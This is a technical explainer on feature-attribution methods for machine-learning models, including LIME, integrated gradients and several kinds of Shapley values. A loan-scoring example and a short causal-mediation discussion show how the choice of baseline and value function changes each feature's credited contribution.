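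According to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers still have no agreed rule for setting the kernel width. A strongly curved model needs a narrow kernel, but the user of a black-box model usually does not know how curved it is.

#### Bins and samples in tables of data

For tables of numbers, the standard LIME software by default divides each feature's values into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. The linear model's inputs then record only whether each feature of a copy falls in the same bin as the applicant's. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the coefficients for a large number of samples. If the model being explained is itself linear, a feature's LIME coefficient is its weight in that model multiplied by the difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means.

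Suppose tenure is spread evenly from eight years below average to eight years above. The four bins have means of −6, −2, 2 and 6. The applicant with x1 = −3 is in the second bin, so the coefficient is 2 · (−2 − 2/3), or about −5.3, fairly close to the contribution of −6. But someone with x1 = −1 also gets −5.3, although their tenure contributes only −2. Someone with x1 = −4.5 is in the lowest bin and gets −16 instead of −9. With five bins, the person with x1 = −1 is in the middle bin and gets exactly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in an experiment with ten features, where switching from four bins to five eliminated nearly every coefficient of a linear model.

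They also proved that LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model ignores, and that the kernel width does not affect the coefficients when the model is linear. When the model is nonlinear, changing the width can reverse a coefficient's sign, as they showed with a model trained on wine data.

If users switch the bins off, LIME reports a slope per standard deviation of the feature, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) points out. With the evenly spread tenures, the standard deviation is about 4.6 years, so LIME would report about 9.2 instead of 2. Dividing by 4.6 and multiplying by −3 recovers the contribution of −6. The raw coefficient is not comparable with a Shapley value.

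The sampling can also mislead, because the default method draws each feature independently even when features are closely related in the data. It would therefore query the bank's model about people with very short tenures and very high incomes, who may hardly exist. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that the model's behaviour on such samples may not match its behaviour on real data.

#### Making LIME more stable

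Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. Patel explained 120 predictions of an income classifier several times each and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than Kernel SHAP. The two methods had different computing budgets, so the figures apply to those settings and not to the methods in general.

Several variants reduce this variation:

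- S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).
- DLIME replaces the random copies with neighbourhoods found by clustering the data, so every run gives the same result.
- OptiLIME searches for the kernel width with the best balance between stability and accuracy near the case.
- GLIME builds the distance weighting into the sampling, so that it does not waste most samples on distant copies that barely count.

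*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the last three. But an explanation that never changes can still be wrong. In the example with bins, more samples would make the coefficient vary less around −5.3, even though the person's tenure contributes −2.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the list of a model's slopes at a single point. Neural network software can compute all of these slopes in one backward pass, without sampling. The method called gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value.

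For the applicant, gradient times input gives 2 · (−3) = −6 and 3 · (−4) = −12, but only because the bank measures both features from the average. If the bank recorded tenure as 5 years rather than as 3 years below the average of 8, the method would give 2 · 5 = +10 for tenure instead of −6. It always uses zero as its baseline, whether or not zero is a sensible comparison.

Slopes can also miss the effect of a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with a function equivalent to min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, although x is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. A bank's model would behave this way if income stopped improving the score above a certain level.

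Looking slightly further around the case helps only partly. SmoothGrad averages the slopes at many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.16. A straight line fitted to the same copies, as in LIME without bins, has the same slope. With much less noise, both methods return almost zero. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LIME because it isn't guaranteed to sample beyond the flat region.

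#### The path integral

Their own method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x and averages the slopes along the way:

IG(i) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. For min(x, 1), with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

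This agreement is the completeness property, another name for efficiency. Over a tiny step along the line, the score changes by the sum of each feature's slope times the change in that feature. Adding these terms across all features and steps gives the total difference in score between the case and the baseline, and adding them for one feature gives its contribution. A program must approximate this with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually bring the total within 5% of the correct figure. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

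The argument holds only if the score has no jumps. The bank's 10-point penalty is a jump that occurs as soon as tenure and income both drop below average. Everywhere else on the line from the average applicant to the refused one, the slopes are still 2 and 3. Integrated gradients therefore returns −6 and −12, which leaves out the penalty and adds up to −18 when the real gap is −28. Checking the sum would expose the error, but using more steps would not fix it.

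Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to examine a neural network that predicts what kind of answer a question requires. The method attributed the predictions mostly to sensible phrases such as "how many", but it also showed that the network treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

#### Agreement on straight models, divergence on curved ones

For the bank's original formula, every method gives −6 and −12 after multiplying slopes by distances, because the slopes are the same at the applicant, along a line, and across a cloud of samples. On a curved model, the result depends on where a method measures the slopes. The following examples all use a baseline of zero, and the last two have two features.

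| Method | Loan score | min(x, 1) at x = 2 | x1·x2 at (1, 1) | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −6, −12 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −6, −12 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Replacing one feature at a time | −6, −12 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | −6, −12 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Total to explain | −18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both add up correctly in every column, but they disagree about min(x1, x2). The Shapley value averages over paths that change one feature at a time. Neither feature can raise the minimum until the other has risen too, so they share the credit. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x1 is always the smaller of the two, so x1 gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer over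 the other is somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients was originally said to be the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that do single out the method. As with the Shapley value, such a proof helps only someone who wants an explanation to satisfy those axioms.

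Ancona and colleagues proved that no method in their comparison can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model is linear. These methods give each feature a single number, which cannot show how features combine. In one test, they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, starting with those each method ranked most important. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the ranking from replacing one pixel at a time changed the output faster. After that, the ranking from integrated gradients did better because it captured pixels that mattered mainly as a group.

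### Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. This works less well for a loan, because an income of zero is an extremely bad income rather than a missing one. Even for images, a black baseline gives black pixels zero credit when the model relies on them, because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero.

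The choice of baseline can change which features get credit. Sarpong and Commey use the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but x2 gets everything if it is (1, 0), because x1 has not changed. Both answers are correct for their own comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers. It also cautions that a baseline that sets many variables to their averages may describe a state that never occurs, where a model may behave oddly.

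One response is to use many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such methods, including expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. For the bank's original formula, this again gives −6 and −12, because averaging over all applicants gives the same result as comparing with the average applicant. The results can differ for a curved model.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a more specific rule. The baseline should be the closest point to the case that resembles the real data and lies on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. In their tests on synthetic data, baselines far from the case or outside the data produced a confusing mix of positive and negative contributions, while the closest boundary point gave contributions that all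 supported the predicted class.

For the loan, this rule compares the applicant with the closest person who scores exactly 40. That person has x1 ≈ −1.8 and x2 ≈ −2.2, so the contributions are about −2.5 for tenure and −5.5 for income. Together they account for the 8 points the applicant lacked. But another applicant with x1 = 3 and x2 = −8 also scores 32 and gets the same two contributions, even though their tenure is three years above average. In a linear model, the direction to the closest boundary point depends only on the weights, so the explanation no longer reflects what is unusual about the person. The explanation also changes if the bank records income in euros instead of thousands of euros, because that changes which point is closest. Morasso and colleagues recommend reporting the distance and the accumulated slopes separately, which recovers some of the lost information.

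Changing the path can also reduce the influence of the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path that restores an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. On 500 images, a quality score based on adding and deleting the highest-ranked pixels ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 across black, average and blurred baselines for ordinary integrated gradients, and from 0.31 to 0.35 for the new path. Reducing the baseline's influence is useful when the baseline is only a technical setting, but not when it defines the question, as it does for a loan applicant.

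### Access to the model and direct contributions

LIME only queries the model, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the code, but it needs many queries. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds, while a prediction by a large image network took about 10 minutes. Integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients, and they have to be informative. A decision tree's score is constant except where it jumps, so its gradients are zero almost everywhere and gradient methods cannot explain it.

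In their standard form, all these methods report direct contributions only. When LIME changes the tenure in a copy, it does not calculate the income a person with that tenure would have earned. A slope for tenure measures how the score changes when tenure changes and income stays fixed. Integrated gradients moves both features along its line, but it attributes to income every change in the score that comes through the income field. All these calculations change only the model's inputs, which Janzing and colleagues distinguish from a person's real features.

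If the bank's model used only income, with the score 50 + 3·x2, all these methods would therefore give tenure a weight of zero, even though longer tenure raises income and so raises the score.

More realistic sampling does not solve this problem. Suppose a variant of LIME draws copies in which tenure and income vary together as they do in the data, and reports only tenure. With the bank's original formula, the slope would be 8 instead of 2, because it would also include the effect of the income that goes with tenure. That happens to equal the total effect of another year in the job. But the slope would also be 8 if the same correlation arose because better-paid people stayed longer, and then another year of tenure would add only 2 points. Telling these cases apart requires a causal graph, which causal versions of integrated gradients take as an additional input.

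## Choosing what stands in for a feature that is left out

When LIME sampled tenure and income jointly, its slope for tenure rose from 2 to 8, although the bank's formula had not changed. Shapley values also depend on what replaces the features outside a coalition, and researchers have disagreed openly since 2019 about what the replacement should be.

### Four kinds of replacement

In the formulas below, f is the model, x(S) is the applicant's values for the features in coalition S, and "rest" means all the other features. X is a random applicant from the data, and E is an average over such applicants.

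- Single reference: v(S) = f( x(S), r(rest) ). The missing values come from one chosen case r, such as the average applicant.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f( x(S), X(rest) ) ]. The missing values come from random applicants, whatever the known values are.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X(S) = x(S) ]. The missing values come only from applicants who share the known values.
- Restricted: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X(S) = x(S)), X ∈ Z ]. An intervention sets the known values, and the average covers only combinations in a region Z of plausible cases.

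Janzing and colleagues stress that marginal draws keep the joint distribution of the missing values. A program can therefore copy all the missing values from the same random applicant. These values fit one another, but they may not fit the known values.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) introduced the restricted version in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. In practice, a second model learns to recognise plausible cases, and the program averages only over replacements that this model classifies as plausible.

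Many papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real cases lie.

### Recalculating the loan refusal

For a linear model, conditional values need no sampling. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) showed in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that it is enough to enter the known values together with the expected values of the other features. Someone with x1 = −3 has an expected x2 of 2·(−3) = −6. In the other direction, suppose the expected x1 is 0.25·x2, so that someone with x2 = −4 has an expected x1 of −1. (The factor is smaller than 1/2 because tenure and income are only partly correlated, and a prediction from either one falls back towards the average.)

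With only tenure known, the score is then 50 − 6 − 18 = 26. With only income known, it is 50 − 2 − 12 = 36.

| Values known | Marginal | Conditional | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tenure only | 44 | 26 | 26 |
| Income only | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| Both | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Contribution of tenure | −6 | −14 | −13 |
| Contribution of income | −12 | −4 | −5 |

In the conditional column, tenure changes the score by 26 − 50 = −24 if it comes first and by 32 − 36 = −4 if it comes second, which averages to −14. Income changes the score by 36 − 50 = −14 if it comes first and by 32 − 26 = +6 if it comes second, which averages to −4. Income raises the score when it comes second because the applicant earns more than people with such short tenures usually do.

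These values differ from the marginal ones because each feature gets half of the points it predicts for the other. A tenure of −3 predicts a low income, which is worth −18 points, so −9 points move from income to tenure. Income in turn predicts a somewhat short tenure, which is worth −2 points, so −1 point moves from tenure to income. Tenure therefore gets −6 − 9 + 1 = −14. Both pairs of contributions add up to −18, but the main reason for the low score is income in the marginal pair and tenure in this one.

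In the restricted column, a combination counts as plausible if x2 lies within 3 of 2·x1, and all replacements inside that band are equally likely. An applicant with x2 = −4 can then have an x1 between −3.5 and −0.5, so the average replacement is −2 and the score is 50 − 4 − 12 = 34. A band this narrow gives almost the same result as the conditional values, while a band wide enough to include everyone would give −6 and −12 again. Taufiq and colleagues let the user choose the region, so the result depends partly on that choice.

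Using the average applicant as the single reference also gives −6 and −12, but this agreement depends on the formula being linear. Suppose the bank adds the 10-point penalty for low tenure combined with low income, and the two features follow a joint normal distribution. Three in eight applicants then incur the penalty, so the average score is 46.25. When only one low value is known and the other feature is replaced at random, the penalty applies half the time. The average score is then 39 if tenure is known and 33 if income is known. The marginal values are about −9.1 and −15.1, compared with −11 and −17 when the average applicant is the reference.

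### A feature the model ignores

Now suppose the bank's model uses only income, with the score 50 + 3·x2. The applicant scores 38 and still doesn't get the loan. The marginal values are 0 for tenure and −12 for income.

The conditional values are −9 for tenure and −3 for income. With only tenure known, the expected score is 50 + 3·(−6) = 32, so adding tenure first lowers the score by 18. Adding it second changes nothing, because the program never reads tenure. The average is −9, so the method assigns tenure three quarters of the total reduction of 12 points.

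Income's score also depends on whether the explanation lists tenure, even though the model doesn't use it. Income gets −12 when it is the only feature listed, and −3 when tenure is added. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, body mass index received credit and the other features lost some.

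Restricting the draws does not solve this problem in the loan example, where tenure again gets −9 with the 3,000-euro band. Taufiq and colleagues criticise conditional values because two correlated features can receive similar credit when the model depends on only one of them. They present their method as less sensitive to correlation, but for the loan that would be true only with a much wider band.

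### The argument for intervening on the inputs

SHAP's definition uses conditional values for the features left out, but Kernel SHAP uses marginal draws. Aas and colleagues aimed to bring those draws closer to the conditional values. Janzing and colleagues replied that marginal draws were already correct and that the change was a conceptual mistake.

To explain an algorithm, they intervene on the numbers in its input fields and not on a person's real features. Changing one field does not alter another, so an intervention on the inputs in S leaves the distribution of the others unchanged:

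E[ Y | do(X(S) = x(S)) ] = E[ f( x(S), X(rest) ) ]

Here Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, so on this view it is exactly the quantity wanted.

In their best example, two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and the model returns the first. The average output is 1/2. When both features are 1, conditional values give each of them 1/4, although changing the second could never change the output. If the second feature were a protected attribute, an auditor would be wrong to take its 1/4 as proof that the model uses the attribute.

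Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on explaining linear models, but these support marginal values less than they seem to. The experiments took a feature's correct contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average, and marginal values came closer to this. For a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the definition of a correct contribution already favoured marginal values.

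A test by Chen and colleagues is closer to an applicant's situation. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. Again, this follows partly from the arithmetic, because the log odds are a linear function of the features and the marginal value measures the effect of exactly this replacement. The result still matters to someone who suspects an error in one of the fields, since correcting a field that the model does not use cannot change the prediction. It gives little evidence about what happens when a person's circumstances change, because a real change in one feature can change others.

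### The argument for respecting the data

Aas and colleagues argue that ignoring dependence between features can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In a simulation with ten features and skewed data, the average error was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for their best method. That method fills in missing values from similar training cases when at most three features are known, and assumes a normal distribution otherwise. But they measured the error against the exact conditional values, which their method is designed to estimate. Their test is therefore as circular as Janzing and colleagues' experiments, which also judged a method by its proponents' own definition.

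The strongest practical example from Aas and colleagues is a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features, all calculated from a year of account balances and transactions. Many of these features overlap, so the researchers combined them into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method was the one that lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true explanation, so the example can't show which method is right, but it shows that the choice of method can reverse the explanation a real customer would receive.

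Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) raise a different objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, which is that marginal draws combine parts of different cases into "highly unrealistic inputs". LIME's default sampling creates the same kind of input. A linear formula gives predictable outputs for such inputs, but a neural network trained on none of them might return almost anything, and those outputs would go into the average.

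One test compared marginal and conditional values on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In ordinary cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the largest contributions to those five features. Marginal values did not do this in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal draws mixed values from different cases, which created new outliers during the calculation.

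This is better evidence than either side's accuracy tests, because the correct answer comes from how Frye and colleagues made the data, not from a definition of the Shapley value. But it is an unusually hard case for marginal values, since an outlier detector is designed to flag the broken relationships between features that the draws create.

#### Different formulas, same decisions

Frye and colleagues also question whether it matters which features a formula mentions. Suppose x2 were always 2·x1. Each real applicant would then get the same score from the formulas 50 + 2·x1 + 3·x2, 50 + 8·x1 and 50 + 4·x2. For example, an applicant with x1 = −3 and x2 = −6 would score 26 under all three.

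| Formula | Marginal values (tenure, income) | Conditional values (tenure, income) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 | −6, −18 | −12, −12 |
| 50 + 8·x1 | −24, 0 | −12, −12 |
| 50 + 4·x2 | 0, −24 | −12, −12 |

The three explanations reflect real differences between the programs. A typing error in the income field, for example, would change the result of two of them and not the third. The explanations look arbitrary if only the decisions matter, because the decisions they explain are the same.

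Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex, and the new version made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Sex now had a marginal value of zero, while its conditional value stayed about the same. They conclude that marginal values can hide a dependence on sensitive attributes. Another reading is that the two values measure different things, since the new network hardly uses the field for sex but reaches nearly the same results through features that carry the same information.

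A researcher sometimes wants to find relevant features even if the model doesn't use them, as when a biologist studies which genes matter in a disease. Chen and colleagues took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a dropped gene could still receive credit. Chen and colleagues also solved the problem by fitting an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, and explaining it with marginal values.

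### Attempts at a compromise

Minorics and Blöbaum, two of the three researchers who had defended marginal values in 2019, later accepted part of the objection. With Taufiq, they point out that a model can match the true function on every real case and still have very different marginal values, because the two differ on cases that never occur. Someone can also exploit this deliberately. Taufiq and colleagues cite earlier work on models that use race in decisions about real people but behave differently on artificial combinations of features, so that race gets no credit in the explanation. The defence that marginal values correctly describe the program is much weaker in this case, since the program does use race when applied to real people.

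They still regard intervention as the correct way to hold a feature fixed. The restricted value function combines intervention with a limit on where the model is queried. As the loan example shows, this limit brings back some of the correlation they wanted to avoid.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports that conditional values can also be manipulated, even when calculated accurately. One proposed remedy multiplies each prediction by the input's probability density, a measure of how common the input is. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. In their example, the model is exp(x1²/2) and the two features are independent and normally distributed. Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so x1 gets a value of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

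Conditional values are also harder to obtain in practice, because they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and a poor estimate distorts the explanation. Marginal draws need only a sample of real cases. The branch-counting version of Tree SHAP is not an easy way to get a good estimate. In Aas and colleagues' ten-feature simulation with skewed data, its error was 1.18, the same as Kernel SHAP's.

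One way to avoid modelling the whole distribution is to train a regression that predicts the model's output from the known features alone. Each set of known features can need its own regression, so eight features can require more than 250. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make these predictions without retraining. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the paper's comparisons. In the others, it was only slightly worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time. In one simulation with normally distributed data, methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution did better, but they became notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution. Faster estimation makes conditional values more practical, but it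 does not answer Janzing and colleagues' objection, which applies even to perfectly estimated values.

### The 2026 taxonomy and checklist

Researchers still disagree about whether conditional or marginal values are the standard choice. Olsen and Christensen write that conditional values have "become standard" and leave marginal values out of their comparison. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also develops statistical theory for the conditional definition. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey instead recommend marginal Tree SHAP as the default for tabular data. They also recommend discussing conditional values when a correlation is structural and meaningful, such as when one column is a function of another.

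Their taxonomy sorts attribution methods by five choices:

- the value function
- the reference case
- the path from the reference to the case
- the distribution of altered copies
- the rule for passing credit back through a neural network

They argue that no method avoids such choices, so a report should state them. Their checklist has ten items, which would look like this for the loan:

| Item to report | In the loan example |
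|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The bank's formula; the score, not the decision |
| 2. Features and how they are grouped | Tenure and income, separately |
| 3. Baseline | The average over all applicants, 50 |
| 4. Value function | Marginal or conditional |
| 5. Path or choice of coalitions | All four coalitions |
| 6. Axioms satisfied | Efficiency; zero for unused features only with marginal values |
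| 7. Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the contributions change when the weights are randomised |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | How well the contributions predict the effect of changed inputs, and how much they vary between similar applicants |
| 10. Known failure modes | Tenure and income are correlated |

Even a reader who knows the model, applicant and baseline needs item 4 to tell whether to expect −6 and −12 or −14 and −4, so the checklist would remove much of the confusion in this dispute. The bank would still have to choose which pair to report, and that choice depends on what the reader wants to know. The default does not determine the choice in the loan example, because tenure raises income there and the correlation is arguably structural.

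### Which question each replacement answers

A single reference explains why this applicant scored differently from one particular person. Marginal values show how the program used the number in a field, compared with the numbers that usually appear there. They suit an auditor checking what the program reads, or an applicant looking for a mistake in the data. Restricted values address the same question while ignoring how the program treats people who do not exist, but correlations have some influence on the result.

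Conditional values measure how much learning a feature changes the expected score. Frye and colleagues show that, as a model approaches the true probabilities, these values come to measure how well each feature predicts the real outcome. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten.

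A feature can predict an outcome well even when changing the feature would not change the outcome. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, give the example of a feature that is a consequence of the outcome. The bank cannot learn from any of the four replacements whether another year in the job would make the applicant more likely to repay.

The conditional value of −9 for tenure, which the model does not use, cannot be read as tenure's indirect effect through income. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) show why in *Causal Shapley Values* by comparing four causal structures for two features: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, both have a common cause, or each affects the other. If the data look the same in all four, the conditional values are the same too. Tenure would get −9 if staying in a job raised income, but it would also get −9 if higher pay made people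 stay, in which case tenure would have no effect on income.

Even when tenure affects income, conditional values do not match the causal effects. In the bank's original formula, 1 of the points assigned to income comes from tenure because a low income suggests a short tenure, although income does not affect tenure in the example. Conditional values reflect a correlation in both directions, while an indirect effect runs only from cause to effect. Marginal values leave out indirect effects. Measuring indirect effects requires a causal graph, which Heskes and colleagues use to define causal Shapley values.

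## Splitting a feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part

The idea of splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts is older than SHAP. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In the loan example, tenure is the cause, income is the mediator and the score is the outcome.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

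*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines three effects of changing a cause from a reference value x* to a new value x. Here Y(x) is the outcome when an intervention sets the cause to x, and Z(x) is the mediator's resulting value.

| Effect | Definition | In the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[ Y(x) ] − E[ Y(x*) ] | 26 − 50 = −24 |
| Natural direct | E[ Y(x, Z(x*)) ] − E[ Y(x*) ] | 44 − 50 = −6 |
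| Natural indirect | E[ Y(x*, Z(x)) ] − E[ Y(x*) ] | 32 − 50 = −18 |

The loan figures compare a tenure three years below average with an average tenure. The shorter tenure lowers the expected income to x2 = −6, so the expected score falls to 50 − 6 − 18 = 26. For the natural direct effect, tenure changes but income stays at the level it would have had with average tenure. For the natural indirect effect, tenure stays average and income drops to the level that the short tenure would have produced. (The 32 in that row only happens to equal the applicant's own score.)

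For a controlled direct effect, the analyst instead fixes the mediator at a chosen value. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the treatment the patient would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if the analyst fixes the aspirin at a sufficient dose. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because fixing the mediator cannot block the direct path.

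Both natural effects matter in discrimination cases. Pearl quotes an American court whose central question was about the direct effect, namely whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". If a law stopped employers from learning applicants' gender, any remaining effect of gender on hiring would be indirect, through qualifications. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect.

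In the loan example, the direct effect of −6 and the indirect effect of −18 add up to the total effect of −24, but the two parts may not add up to the total when a model isn't linear. Suppose the bank again deducts 10 points when tenure and income are both below average. Consider a person with average values whose income would follow tenure exactly. Shortening this person's tenure by three years lowers the score from 50 to 16, a total effect of −34. The natural direct effect is still −6 and the natural indirect effect is still −18, because neither change alone triggers the penalty.

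*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out two ways to divide the whole effect. If tenure changes first, the direct part is −6 and the indirect part is −28. If income changes first, the direct part is −16 and the indirect part is −18. As in the Shapley calculation, whichever change comes second gets the whole penalty.

Natural effects are difficult to measure in people because, as Robins and Greenland pointed out, an experiment would have to test the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Pearl shows that ordinary data can be enough under certain assumptions, such as a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. For the bank's program, anyone with access can compute the score for any combination of tenure and income, so only the response of income to tenure has to come from data and assumptions about the world.

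### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues bring these effects into the Shapley calculation with the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X(S) = x(S)) ]

Janzing and colleagues use the same notation to defend marginal values, but they intervene on the program's input fields. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the person's real features, so setting one feature also changes the features it influences.

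If an intervention sets the applicant's tenure to −3, the expected score is 26, as in the mediation table. If it sets income to −4, the expected score is 50 − 12 = 38, because changing someone's income does not change how long they have been in the job. The conditional value function gave 36 here, since a low income is evidence of a short tenure even though it doesn't cause one.

When a feature i joins a coalition S, the change in the expected score has a direct and an indirect part. In the formulas below, "rest" means the features still unset, and do(S) is short for do(X(S) = x(S)).

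- Direct: E[ f(x(S), xi, X(rest)) | do(S) ] − E[ f(x(S), Xi, X(rest)) | do(S) ]
- Indirect: E[ f(x(S), xi, X(rest)) | do(S, i) ] − E[ f(x(S), xi, X(rest)) | do(S) ]

The direct line replaces feature i with the applicant's value while the unset features keep their old distribution. The indirect line then updates that distribution to reflect the new value of feature i. The middle term cancels when the two lines are added, so the direct and indirect parts always sum to the whole change, even with the 10-point penalty.

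| Step | Direct | Indirect | Change in the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure first | −6 | −18 | 50 to 26 |
| Income second | +6 | 0 | 26 to 32 |
| Income first | −12 | 0 | 50 to 38 |
| Tenure second | −6 | 0 | 38 to 32 |

Tenure's average contribution over the two orders is −15, of which −6 is direct and −9 is indirect. Income's average contribution is −3, all of it direct. The two contributions add up to −18, as the efficiency property requires.

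The indirect part of the Shapley value, −9, is half of the natural indirect effect, −18. In the ordering where income comes first, an intervention has already fixed income, so tenure cannot act through it and the indirect part is zero. In the other ordering it is −18, and the average of the two is −9. An applicant who wants to know how many points they lost because short tenure lowered their pay therefore needs the natural indirect effect rather than the Shapley value.

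### Putting causes before effects

Half of the average comes from an order in which income changes before tenure, although tenure causally precedes income in the example. Frye, Rowat and Feige leave out such orders in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). In the main version of their method, every known cause must come before its effects. This breaks the symmetry axiom but preserves efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. They argue that symmetry can be undesirable when two features carry the same information. If one fully determines the other, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause.

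For the loan, only the order with tenure first remains, so tenure gets −24 and income gets +6. Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function, but the causal one gives the same result here.

Income's contribution has changed from negative to positive. At x2 = −4, the applicant's income is below average but 2,000 euros above the −6 that this tenure predicts, which adds 6 points at 3 points per thousand euros. The asymmetric explanation attributes the predictable part of the low income to tenure and the rest to income. Yet an average income would have raised the score to 44, enough to get the loan. A refusal letter that listed income as a point in the applicant's favour would hide the easiest way to reverse the decision.

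Four kinds of Shapley value now exist for the same refusal:

| Shapley values | Tenure, direct | Tenure, indirect | Income, direct | Income, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −6 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Conditional | −5 | −9 | −3 | −1 |
| Causal, symmetric | −6 | −9 | −3 | 0 |
| Causal, asymmetric | −6 | −18 | +6 | 0 |

The conditional row uses the same two-line split, but with observing instead of intervening. Income's "indirect" contribution of −1 is shifted to it from tenure only because the two are correlated.

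Asymmetric values can use very rough causal knowledge. For a neural network that predicted high incomes from US census data, Frye and colleagues assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Its credit came from later features that it helps predict, such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

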